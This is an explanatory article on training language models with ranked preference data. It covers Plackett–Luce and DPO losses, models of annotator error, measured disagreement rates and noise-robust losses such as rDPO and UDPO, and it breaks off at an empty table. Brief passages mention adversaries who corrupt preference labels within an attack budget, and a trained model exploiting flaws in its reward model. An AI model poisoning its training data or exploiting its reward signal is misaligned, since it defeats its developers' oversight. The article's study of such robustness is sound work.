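# Training on ranked responses when annotators' rankings are noisy or adversarial

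## Ranked responses and the loss that trains on them

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. By then the model can already produce fluent answers, and the aim is to make it produce the answers people prefer. Developers collect several responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model rank them from best to worst, and then adjust the model being trained so that high-ranked responses become more probable and low-ranked ones less probable. They do this with a loss function, a formula whose value is high when the model's probabilities conflict with the ranking and low when they match it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower that value.

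Some of the rankings are wrong because annotators make mistakes or disagree, and a few may mislead on purpose. Researchers have proposed several loss functions meant to withstand such errors. Most of them modify the ordinary ranking loss, so we explain that loss first.

### Where the rankings come from

Rankings originally came from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons faster for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by asking contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. If K is the list length, meaning the number of responses ranked for one prompt, a single ranking implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 when K is 4 and 36 when K is 9. OpenAI then trained its reward model on those pairs rather than on the ranking as a whole.

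An AI judge is cheaper than human annotators. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 saw all four answers at once, which was meant to keep its scoring consistent. Sorting the answers by average score gives each prompt a ranking with K = 4, except when there are ties. Much of the later research on ranked responses reuses this dataset or its prompts.

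The remaining source is a reward model, a network trained on comparisons to predict which responses people will prefer. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt, had an 11-billion-parameter reward model compare every pair, and labelled each response with its average probability of winning. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) sorted five responses by reward score and discarded any list in which two neighbours scored too close together, which suggests that they did not fully trust the order of closely scored responses.

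### From pairs to scores

For a given prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation uses two policies: the trained model, whose parameters change, and the reference model, a frozen copy from before the preference stage. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned on good example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the trained model may exploit flaws in an imperfect reward model instead of improving.

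The standard model of a single comparison is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality r, its reward, and that an annotator prefers one response to another with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

The probability that the first response wins is the logistic function of r₁ − r₂. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73.1% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88.1%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change it.

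The older recipe first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with high reward, minus β times a measure of its distance from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. The best policy for the older recipe has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising constant Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. But turning the formula round to solve for the reward gives

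$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the awkward last term is the same for every response to the same prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model needs only differences, the term cancels. What remains is the score

$$g(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the trained model. The DPO loss for one pair is minus the log of the logistic function of the preferred response's score minus the other's.

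A score therefore measures how much a response's probability has changed during training. The trained model normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every score starts at zero. A positive score means that the response has become more probable, though it may still be quite improbable. The constant β converts log-ratios into scores. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.05, so a score of 1 corresponds to a total log-ratio of 20 across all the tokens in the response.

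### A ranking as a series of choices

Plackett and Luce independently proposed the usual extension from pairs to lists, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) notes. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as repeated choice. The annotator picks the best of all K responses, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and sets it aside. Then the annotator picks the best of what remains, and so on down the list. Write σ for an ordering, one of the K! ways to arrange the responses from best to worst, and σ(i) for the response in place i. The probability of the whole ordering is the product of the separate choices:

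$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(g_{\sigma(i)})}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}\exp(g_{\sigma(j)})}$$

Rafailov and colleagues give this version in an appendix. The constant Z(x) cancels at every stage, just as it does for a pair, which is why the same scores can go straight in. Taking minus the log turns the product into a sum and gives the loss:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}\exp(g_{\sigma(j)}) - g_{\sigma(i)}\right]$$

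When σ is the ordering the annotator gave, this is the fixed-ranking loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the baseline and aims to make it robust. The last term in the sum is always zero because only one response remains, so a list of K responses involves K − 1 real choices. With K = 2, the loss becomes log(exp(g₁) + exp(g₂)) − g₁, which is minus the log of the logistic function of g₁ − g₂, exactly the DPO loss.

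The same model can also be derived from assumptions about annotator noise. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes annotators who perceive each response's quality plus a random shock and rank the responses by the result. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. The ordinary loss therefore already allows for some noise, in which annotators often swap responses of nearly equal quality but rarely swap very unequal ones.

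### Three responses and six losses

Take one prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose current scores are 2, 1 and 0. The annotator's ranking is ABC.

The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and they sum to 11.107. The model gives A a probability of 7.389/11.107 = 0.665 of coming first, and minus the log of that is 0.408. With A gone, B faces only C and wins with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731, which adds 0.313. The fixed-ranking loss is 0.408 + 0.313 = 0.721. The same arithmetic for the other five orderings gives:

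| Ordering | First choice | Second choice | Plackett–Luce loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.408 | 0.313 | 0.721 | 0.486 |
| BAC | 1.408 | 0.127 | 1.535 | 0.216 |
| ACB | 0.408 | 1.313 | 1.721 | 0.179 |
| CAB | 2.408 | 0.313 | 2.721 | 0.066 |
| BCA | 1.408 | 2.127 | 3.535 | 0.029 |
| CBA | 2.408 | 1.313 | 3.721 | 0.024 |

The scores favour ABC, but the model gives that exact ranking a probability of slightly less than one half. CBA, which reverses the order of the scores, has the largest loss. At the start of training, all scores are zero, so each ordering has probability 1/6 and a loss of log 6, or about 1.792.

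### Why lists, and whether they help

Ranked lists are practical because an annotator who has read the prompt once can rank several responses to it, and sampling many responses from a shared prompt takes little compute. There is also a statistical argument against splitting a ranking into pairs. In the example, DPO on all three pairs gives losses of 0.313 for A over B, 0.313 for B over C and 0.127 for A over C, or 0.753 in total. That sum treats the pairs as separate observations, although they came from one ranking. Haldar and colleagues argue that this wastes information. OpenAI met a related problem with InstructGPT, where the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when the pairs from each ranking were shuffled into the dataset as if unrelated. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch.

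In two studies, the Plackett–Luce loss outperformed pairwise DPO, but by different margins. Haldar and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps with each loss, then checked how well each model's ordering of fixed responses matched the target ranking. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the Spearman correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.100 with pairwise DPO and 0.113 with the Plackett–Luce loss. Two other models showed smaller gains in the same direction. Tang and Feng found a much larger difference in the quality of generated text. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on partial rankings that identified only the first- and second-place responses out of five. With the Plackett–Luce loss, the model's answers beat the reference answers of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark 47.7% of the time, compared with 38.5% for DPO on the pairs implied by the same top two.

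Liu and colleagues, however, saw no gain from the Plackett–Luce loss. With lists of eight and every pair in use, pairwise DPO won 88.5% of comparisons on a summarisation task, according to their reward model, and the Plackett–Luce loss won 88.3%. On a dialogue task the figures were 91.1% and 90.6%. They attribute this to the Plackett–Luce loss using only the order of the responses and ignoring the sizes of the gaps between them. It treats a list with quality labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second is close to a three-way tie. The advantage of lists therefore appears real in some set-ups, but it depends heavily on how the competing method forms and uses its pairs.

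Training on longer lists did not reliably improve results in two studies. Tang and Feng used another ranking model and varied how many of five places the training data specified. The win rate, corrected for answer length, was 42.0% with two places and 39.9% with four. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the difference was negligible. They suspect that the lower places are harder to judge and so add noise. Wu and colleagues had a reward model rank responses during training and found that increasing the number of responses per list from K = 2 to K = 4 with the ordinary loss did not reliably improve results. For their 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 25.0% of the time with pairs and 23.8% with lists of four.

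Newer listwise methods depart from the Plackett–Luce loss in different ways. LiPO-λ, the method Liu and colleagues recommend, returns to comparing pairs but weights each pair by how much a ranking metric would change if the two responses swapped positions, so the sizes of the gaps matter again. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, train on a smooth approximation of NDCG, a metric that gives the most weight to the top of the list. A Mallows model, under which the better of two responses wins with a fixed probability regardless of the gap between them, performed best in Tang and Feng's tests. f-RPO, from Haldar and colleagues, drops the likelihood and instead separates the distributions of high-ranked and low-ranked responses.

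Other work changes the form of the data. GraphDPO, the method of *Beyond Pairs* (2026), uses a graph of preferences, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses partial orders, which leave some pairs of responses unranked. *GroupDPO* (2026) contrasts groups of responses and reports steady gains over training on single pairs. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of several Plackett–Luce models. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply listwise preferences to image generators in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*. The similarly named method in *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) is reinforcement learning from numerical rewards and does not need ranked preferences.

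Everything so far treats the observed ranking as evidence about quality, with no noise beyond what the model includes. But OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the chance of an error may not depend on how far apart two responses are in quality. Suppose that B is really better than A in the example, and the annotator ranked A first by mistake. The fixed-ranking loss still falls as training pushes the scores further apart in the order ABC, however large the gaps become. If the scores move from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, the loss falls from 0.721 to 0.270, while the loss of the correct ordering, BAC, rises from 1.535 to 2.161.

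## Finding out what errors the rankings contain

Robust loss functions rest on different assumptions about which errors annotators make and how often, so anyone choosing a loss should look at the data first. Ranking A above B when B is slightly better is a small mistake, and ranking the worst response first is a much larger one. An annotator who clicks through without reading supplies no information.

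### Kinds of error

The simplest error model applies to pairs. Under symmetric flips, every pair has the same chance ε of carrying the wrong label, however easy the comparison is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, write the probability of the observed label as

$$P_{\mathrm{obs}}(y_1 \succ y_2) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(y_1 \succ y_2) + \varepsilon\,P(y_2 \succ y_1)$$

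with ε below one half. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer the first response and ε is 0.2, the data show 74%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate in each direction, which would suit annotators who lean towards whichever response appears first.

Errors in rankings need their own definitions, because flipping pairwise labels can produce a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain. For example, if the true order is ABC and only the label for A and C flips, the labels put A over B, B over C and C over A. If each of the three labels flips independently with probability ε, a cycle appears with probability ε(1 − ε), or 16% of the time when ε is 0.2. Wu and colleagues use two such definitions. A near-tie swap exchanges the two neighbouring responses whose quality scores are closest. A top-rank error moves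 a lower-ranked response to first place, as when ABC becomes CAB.

Other models spread the error over all K! orderings. If annotators order the responses uniformly at random, each ordering has probability 1/K!. With three responses, the annotator's ordering is then right one time in six, and any given pair is in the right order half the time. Mallows noise makes an ordering less probable the more pairs it puts in the wrong order, regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. The probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is a constant between 0 (no errors) and 1 (uniformly random). With φ = 0.5 and a true order of ABC, annotators return ABC 38.1% of the time, BAC and ACB 19.0% each, BCA and CAB 9.5% each, and CBA 4.8%.

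Annotators probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality than when one is clearly better. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate this with the Bradley–Terry model, dividing the reward gap by a constant that sets the overall error rate. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses the same method and calls it more realistic than flipping every label with equal probability.

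Gao and colleagues also simulate reward-model error by adding Gaussian noise to each response's true reward and ranking the responses by the noisy rewards. If the scores 2, 1 and 0 were true rewards and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, A and B would be misordered 24% of the time and A and C 7.9%. A real reward model is likely to err more systematically, for instance by overrating long answers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) represents this kind of bias by concentrating flips along a feature unrelated to the true preference. Collecting more labels from the same source does not average out such a bias.

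Annotators also differ in reliability. The classic Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator separate error rates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that these rates are not fixed, because one person's labels may shift with the conditions of annotation. Finally, some errors are deliberate. An adversary who can change up to m labels (the attack budget) will choose the ones that do the most damage, so a model of random mistakes can't predict which labels will be changed.

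### How the kind of error changes the loss

If A, B and C again have scores 2, 1 and 0, and the correct ranking is ABC, moving C to first place raises the Plackett–Luce loss from 0.721 to 2.721, an increase of 2.0. Swapping A and B raises it to 1.535, an increase of only 0.81.

The 2.0 increase comes entirely from the first choice, where the loss is 2.408 with C on top and 0.408 with A. The increase equals the score gap between A and C because the annotator picks from the same three responses either way. The second choice adds 0.313 in both orderings, since the scores are evenly spaced. In BAC the first choice is also wrong, which raises its loss by 1.0. But the second choice is then easier because A is compared only with C, so its loss falls from 0.313 to 0.127 and the net increase is 0.81.

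Wu and colleagues attribute the severity of top-rank errors to the weight of the early choices in the likelihood, which is right about CAB but only part of the explanation. The ordering ACB keeps the first choice correct, yet it adds 1.0 to the loss, more than swapping A and B does, because no later choice remains to offset the increase. CAB has a high loss mainly because it ranks C above two responses, one of them far better than C.

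The error's effect on training depends on the slope of the loss. The table gives each ordering's push on each score, which is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to that score.

| Observed ordering | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (correct) | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |
| BAC | −0.546 | +0.755 | −0.209 |
| ACB | +0.335 | −0.976 | +0.641 |
| CAB | −0.396 | −0.514 | +0.910 |

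Suppose responses A and B are nearly tied and C is clearly worse. If a ranking swaps A and B, training still correctly pushes C down. If it puts C first, training pushes C up hard and pushes A and B down. Near-tie swaps in 10% of rankings therefore do much less harm than putting a clearly worse response first in 10% of them. The type of error may matter less with pairs, since Gao and colleagues found that random flips, gap-dependent flips and reward-model error did similar harm at equal flip rates.

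### What researchers have measured

Papers on robust preference optimisation often state that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong, usually crediting Gao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues still gave this as the usual range in 2026. Gao and colleagues compiled the range from figures in earlier papers rather than measuring it themselves. Those figures included 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and 21–37% for reward models on several datasets. Most such figures are rates of disagreement between two imperfect sources of labels.

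The rate at which annotators disagree differs from the rate at which they err. If two annotators each err independently with probability ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT disagreed about 27% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 16% each, assuming that every comparison has a right answer. The disagreement rate also depends on the number of annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs after setting aside those with only ties or slight preferences. This is higher than 27%, but four people have more chances to disagree than two, so an error rate of just under 12% each would be enough to produce it, ignoring ties. In HelpSteer2, with three to five annotators per pair, 24% of pairs had opposing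 preferences.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority, which is easier to compare across datasets. The share was 63% for MultiPref, 74% for HelpSteer2 and 84% for a set of Reddit summaries, compared with 50% for an even split.

Several teams have checked recorded preferences against a reward model instead. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does this for five open datasets. The reward model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs in four of them, including UltraFeedback, and agreed on more in the fifth, which contains only code. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), another reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs that nobody had deliberately corrupted. When the two disagree, either the label or the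 reward model could be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) offers some evidence that the label often is. Its researchers reversed every label that their model scored as wrong, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, and 20% in the Reddit summaries. DPO on the edited datasets produced higher win rates than DPO on the originals, so the reversals probably corrected more labels than they made wrong.

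The clearest evidence of error comes from annotators who contradict their own earlier rankings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response, but the pattern is consistent with close calls being less reliable.

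In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) also looked for inconsistent annotators, using existing data with ratings from 0 to 100 rather than rankings. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, when the same annotator rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

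The 18.6% figure matters because the errors did not cancel out, although it is not a flip rate or direct evidence about ranked responses. Annotators with above-average inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others did, so removing them moved the results in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards permissiveness. It is also possible that careless ratings drift towards the middle of the scale, which looks like leniency when most prompts are harmful. A model of symmetric flips would miss the shift under either explanation. As they acknowledge, whether filtering out such annotators improves the trained model is an open question.

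### Estimating the errors in a new dataset

A modest amount of relabelling makes the true flip rate observable. Wang and colleagues call it unobservable in practice, which is correct for a dataset with one label per prompt.

Start by drawing a random sample of prompts and having new annotators rank the same responses without seeing the first ranking. For each pair, record the disagreement rate d. If errors are independent and equally common in both rounds, the flip rate is

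$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

With 300 pairs, each from a different prompt, and d = 27%, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 13% to 20% for ε. That rules out a rate of 5% or 40%, but a loss that takes ε as an input must still tolerate some error in the estimate.

The repeated rankings also show which kind of error is present. If most of them differ by one swap between adjacent responses with close scores, near-tie swaps are the main problem. Changes in first place are worth counting separately because of their effect on the loss. If the average Kendall correlation between the two rounds is close to zero, either the orderings are nearly random or the annotators hold opposing views.

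Giving some annotators their own earlier items again, after a delay and in a different order, can help separate real differences between annotators from carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that did this while collecting ratings of how similar two responses were. Annotators agreed little about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet when the same annotators saw a pair again with the responses reversed, every rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, so carelessness does not explain their disagreement.

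The same study included control items, which were pairs of identical responses that an attentive annotator should notice. For rankings, the control can be a response with an obvious planted fault, which should be ranked last. Control items catch little besides inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and a saboteur can answer the control items honestly.

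When annotators have labelled many of the same items, the Dawid–Skene method can estimate each annotator's error rate. It starts from the majority labels, measures how often each annotator departs from them, recomputes the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats until the estimates settle. It assumes that a true label exists and that annotators err independently given that label. Panels of AI judges badly violate the second assumption. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models judging whether one sentence follows from another made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. Relabelling with a second AI judge will therefore tend to understate the error rate, so people should relabel part of the sample. It is also worth testing whether disagreements track response length, order of presentation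 or time of day.

A last check is to look for cycles, where an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This requires separate judgements of every pair, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. If one annotator judges all three pairs among three responses, and labels flip independently, a cycle rate of 9% implies a flip rate of 10%; purely random labels give 25%. Cycles need not come from noise, though. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair in sets of 50 items, varying the wording and presenting each pair in both orders. In nearly every case, the models' choices were more inconsistent than any single set of scores with independent noise could explain. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted them better.

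Cycles can also appear in majority votes when nobody has erred. Suppose three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each ranking is consistent, but two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In a simulation for *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of the possible mixtures of the six orderings of three responses produced such a cycle.

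### When disagreement is not error

All of this assumes that a correct ranking exists, which many researchers dispute. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. Much disagreement has other causes. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and neither preference is a mistake. Errors in the responses themselves, which some annotators may have missed, contributed to 14% of disputed cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

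These proportions depend on the researchers' judgement of why people disagreed, and a plausible reason for a preference does not prove that the annotator would express it again. Different orderings also do not always reflect different values. Chawla and colleagues found several orderings in some models' answers about which of two cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. But *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results that would be hard to dismiss. For each of 107 prompts, three Malaysian participants judged three responses and could accept as many as they liked. At least two responses had majority support for 79% of prompts. Someone asked when Malaysia became independent could defend either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

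A single corrected ranking would erase this information. If six of ten annotators rank our three responses ABC and four rank them CAB, majority correction returns ABC for everyone, and training pushes C down as the worst response, although four of the ten thought it the best. The vote shares preserve more of the disagreement, since everyone prefers A to B but only 60% prefer A to C, and only 60% prefer B to C. Halpern and colleagues train on such shares directly by fitting a small set of reward models so that the fraction of models favouring each response matches the fraction of annotators who did.

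Vote shares alone can't separate opposing preferences from random answers. If half the annotators rank the responses ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone answered at random. Asking the same people to rank the responses again can distinguish the two cases, because members of the two camps will mostly repeat their rankings, while random rankings will match only one time in six. If the camps are real, there is no single true ranking for a robust loss to recover, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

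## Correcting for a known rate of random error

A developer might relabel a sample and conclude that about one pairwise label in five is wrong, with the errors falling at random. Three loss functions take this flip rate ε as an input and try to undo its effect. Each modifies the DPO loss for a single pair, which depends only on the margin Δ, the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The DPO loss is ℓ(Δ) = −log p, where p is the logistic function of Δ and represents the probability that the trained model gives to the observed preference.

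In the running example, the pair ranking A over B has Δ = 1, p = 0.731 and a DPO loss of 0.313. If the annotator had chosen B, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.313.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* derives that, with enough data, plain DPO learns whatever preference rate the labels contain. If the true preference for A over B is 90% and labels are flipped at a rate of 0.2, 74% of the labels favour A, and DPO fits 0.74. It still ranks A above B, because symmetric flips at a rate below one half shrink the margin without reversing it. Reversals come from limited data, since most pairs have only one label and a large model can memorise a wrong one.

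### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, averages the losses for the two possible labels:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

Conservative DPO applies label smoothing, which people already used to train classifiers, to the DPO loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the name to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. With a reward margin of Δ = 1 between the two responses and an assumed error rate of ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513.

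The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − p) for DPO and −(1 − p − ε) for cDPO. The cDPO slope is zero when p = 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.2 means a margin of log 4, or about 1.386. If the margin is larger than this, training shrinks it, which limits how firmly the model can memorise a wrong label.

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is better understood as a limit on confidence than as a correction for noise, because it doesn't recover the true preference. In the 90% example, it fits 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, which is further from 0.9 than plain DPO's 0.74. The labels already contain the flips, and smoothing applies them a second time.

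### Robust DPO

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the flipped loss instead of adding it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues define it as

$$L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the same pair, this gives (0.251 − 0.263)/0.6 = −0.020. A negative loss makes sense here because it is one of two values in an average. If A is the better response, the annotator labels the pair correctly 80% of the time, for a loss of −0.020, and wrongly 20% of the time, for a loss of 1.647. The average is 0.313, exactly the DPO loss on the correct label. rDPO is unbiased in the sense that this equality holds at every margin. In the 90% example, its best fit is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, the true rate.

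The loss pushes the margin up with strength 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls below one third at ε = 0.2. The loss also has no lower limit. As the margin Δ grows, ℓ(Δ) approaches zero while the subtracted ℓ(−Δ) keeps growing, so the loss approaches −εΔ/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2 and a margin of 10, it is −3.33. When many annotators label the same comparison, the minority labels counteract this growth and the scores settle. If each comparison has only one label, no opposing label directly limits the margin, and a model with enough capacity to fit every pair separately can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins. The theory in *Provably Robust DPO* avoids this by assuming bounded parameters and scores.

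Subtraction also makes the training signal noisier, because the loss on a single label varies 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much as the DPO loss does. Under assumptions that include a simple log-linear model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

### UDPO and the likelihood of the observed label

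The remaining approach leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. With symmetric flips, the predicted chance of a label in A's favour is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and minus the log of that is an ordinary likelihood loss for the observed label. With a = ε/(1 − ε), and after dropping a constant that doesn't affect training, it becomes the UDPO loss of Wang and colleagues:

$$L_{\mathrm{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}$$

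For ε = 0.2, a is 0.25, and the pair with Δ = 1 has a loss of 0.225. URM, the reward-model version, uses the same formula but replaces the scores with a reward model's outputs.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wrote down the UDPO likelihood in 2024, before it had that name, but set it aside because its average over random flips does not equal the clean DPO loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used it with a separate flip rate for each example. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because it has the right minimiser, which is a different property from having the right average. In the 90% example, UDPO fits 0.9, as rDPO does. Conservative DPO has neither the right minimiser nor the right average.

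The push from UDPO has a simple reading:

$$-\frac{dL_{\mathrm{UDPO}}}{d\Delta} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+a} - p$$

The fraction is the probability that the label is correct, given the flip rate and the model's current estimate for the pair. At Δ = 1 it is 0.916, and the push is 0.916 − 0.731 = 0.185. At Δ = −4, where the model's estimate strongly contradicts the label, the model gives the observed preference a probability of only 0.018, so the label is far more likely to be flipped than correct. Its probability of being correct is 0.068, and the push is 0.068 − 0.018 = 0.050.

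| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Value at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = −4 | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 1 | Push at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.513 | 0.782 | 0.300 | 0.069 | −0.182 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.315 | 0.833 | 0.602 | 0.351 |
| UDPO | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.013 |

Adding a constant to a loss doesn't affect training, because only the gradient matters. For DPO and rDPO, the gradient with respect to the margin Δ is largest on the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. For UDPO, it is largest at Δ = ½ log a, which is −0.69 here, where the model gets the pair slightly wrong. But UDPO's gradient is also small on correctly labeled pairs that the model strongly contradicts, so a mistake from early in training may be hard to undo. This risk is small at the start, because every margin is zero and the gradient has the same size, 0.300,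 for every pair.

In TRL, a library for training language models, setting the `label_smoothing` argument between 0 and 0.5 turns on conservative DPO, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The same argument sets the flip rate for rDPO, which users select with `loss_type="robust"` in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*. Anyone who sets the flip rate but forgets the loss type will therefore run conservative DPO, which smooths the labels instead of correcting them. TRL's list of losses doesn't include UDPO, but users can add it with one line of code: log(1 + e^Δ) − log(a + e^Δ), with a numerically stable routine for each term.

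### Experiments with random flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews written by GPT-2 Large, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward so that they knew the correct labels. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in reward and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Correcting a reward model in the same way raised the reward after reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94. These runs made fewer than two passes over 10,000 pairs, which left little time for memorisation, so they are a weak test of what happens when the loss has no lower bound.

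"Provably Robust DPO" also reports results from training on HH-RLHF without added flips. An ε of 0.1 gave the best accuracy among the values tried, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2% over the starting model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B on the preferred answers from HH-RLHF and from the Reddit summaries, then trained each model on preference pairs for three passes, with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped on top of whatever errors the data already contained. GPT-5 compared the results with the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 test prompts. They searched for the best setting of each method at each noise level. The win rates for Llama were:

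| Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | Reddit, 0% | Reddit, 20% | Reddit, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
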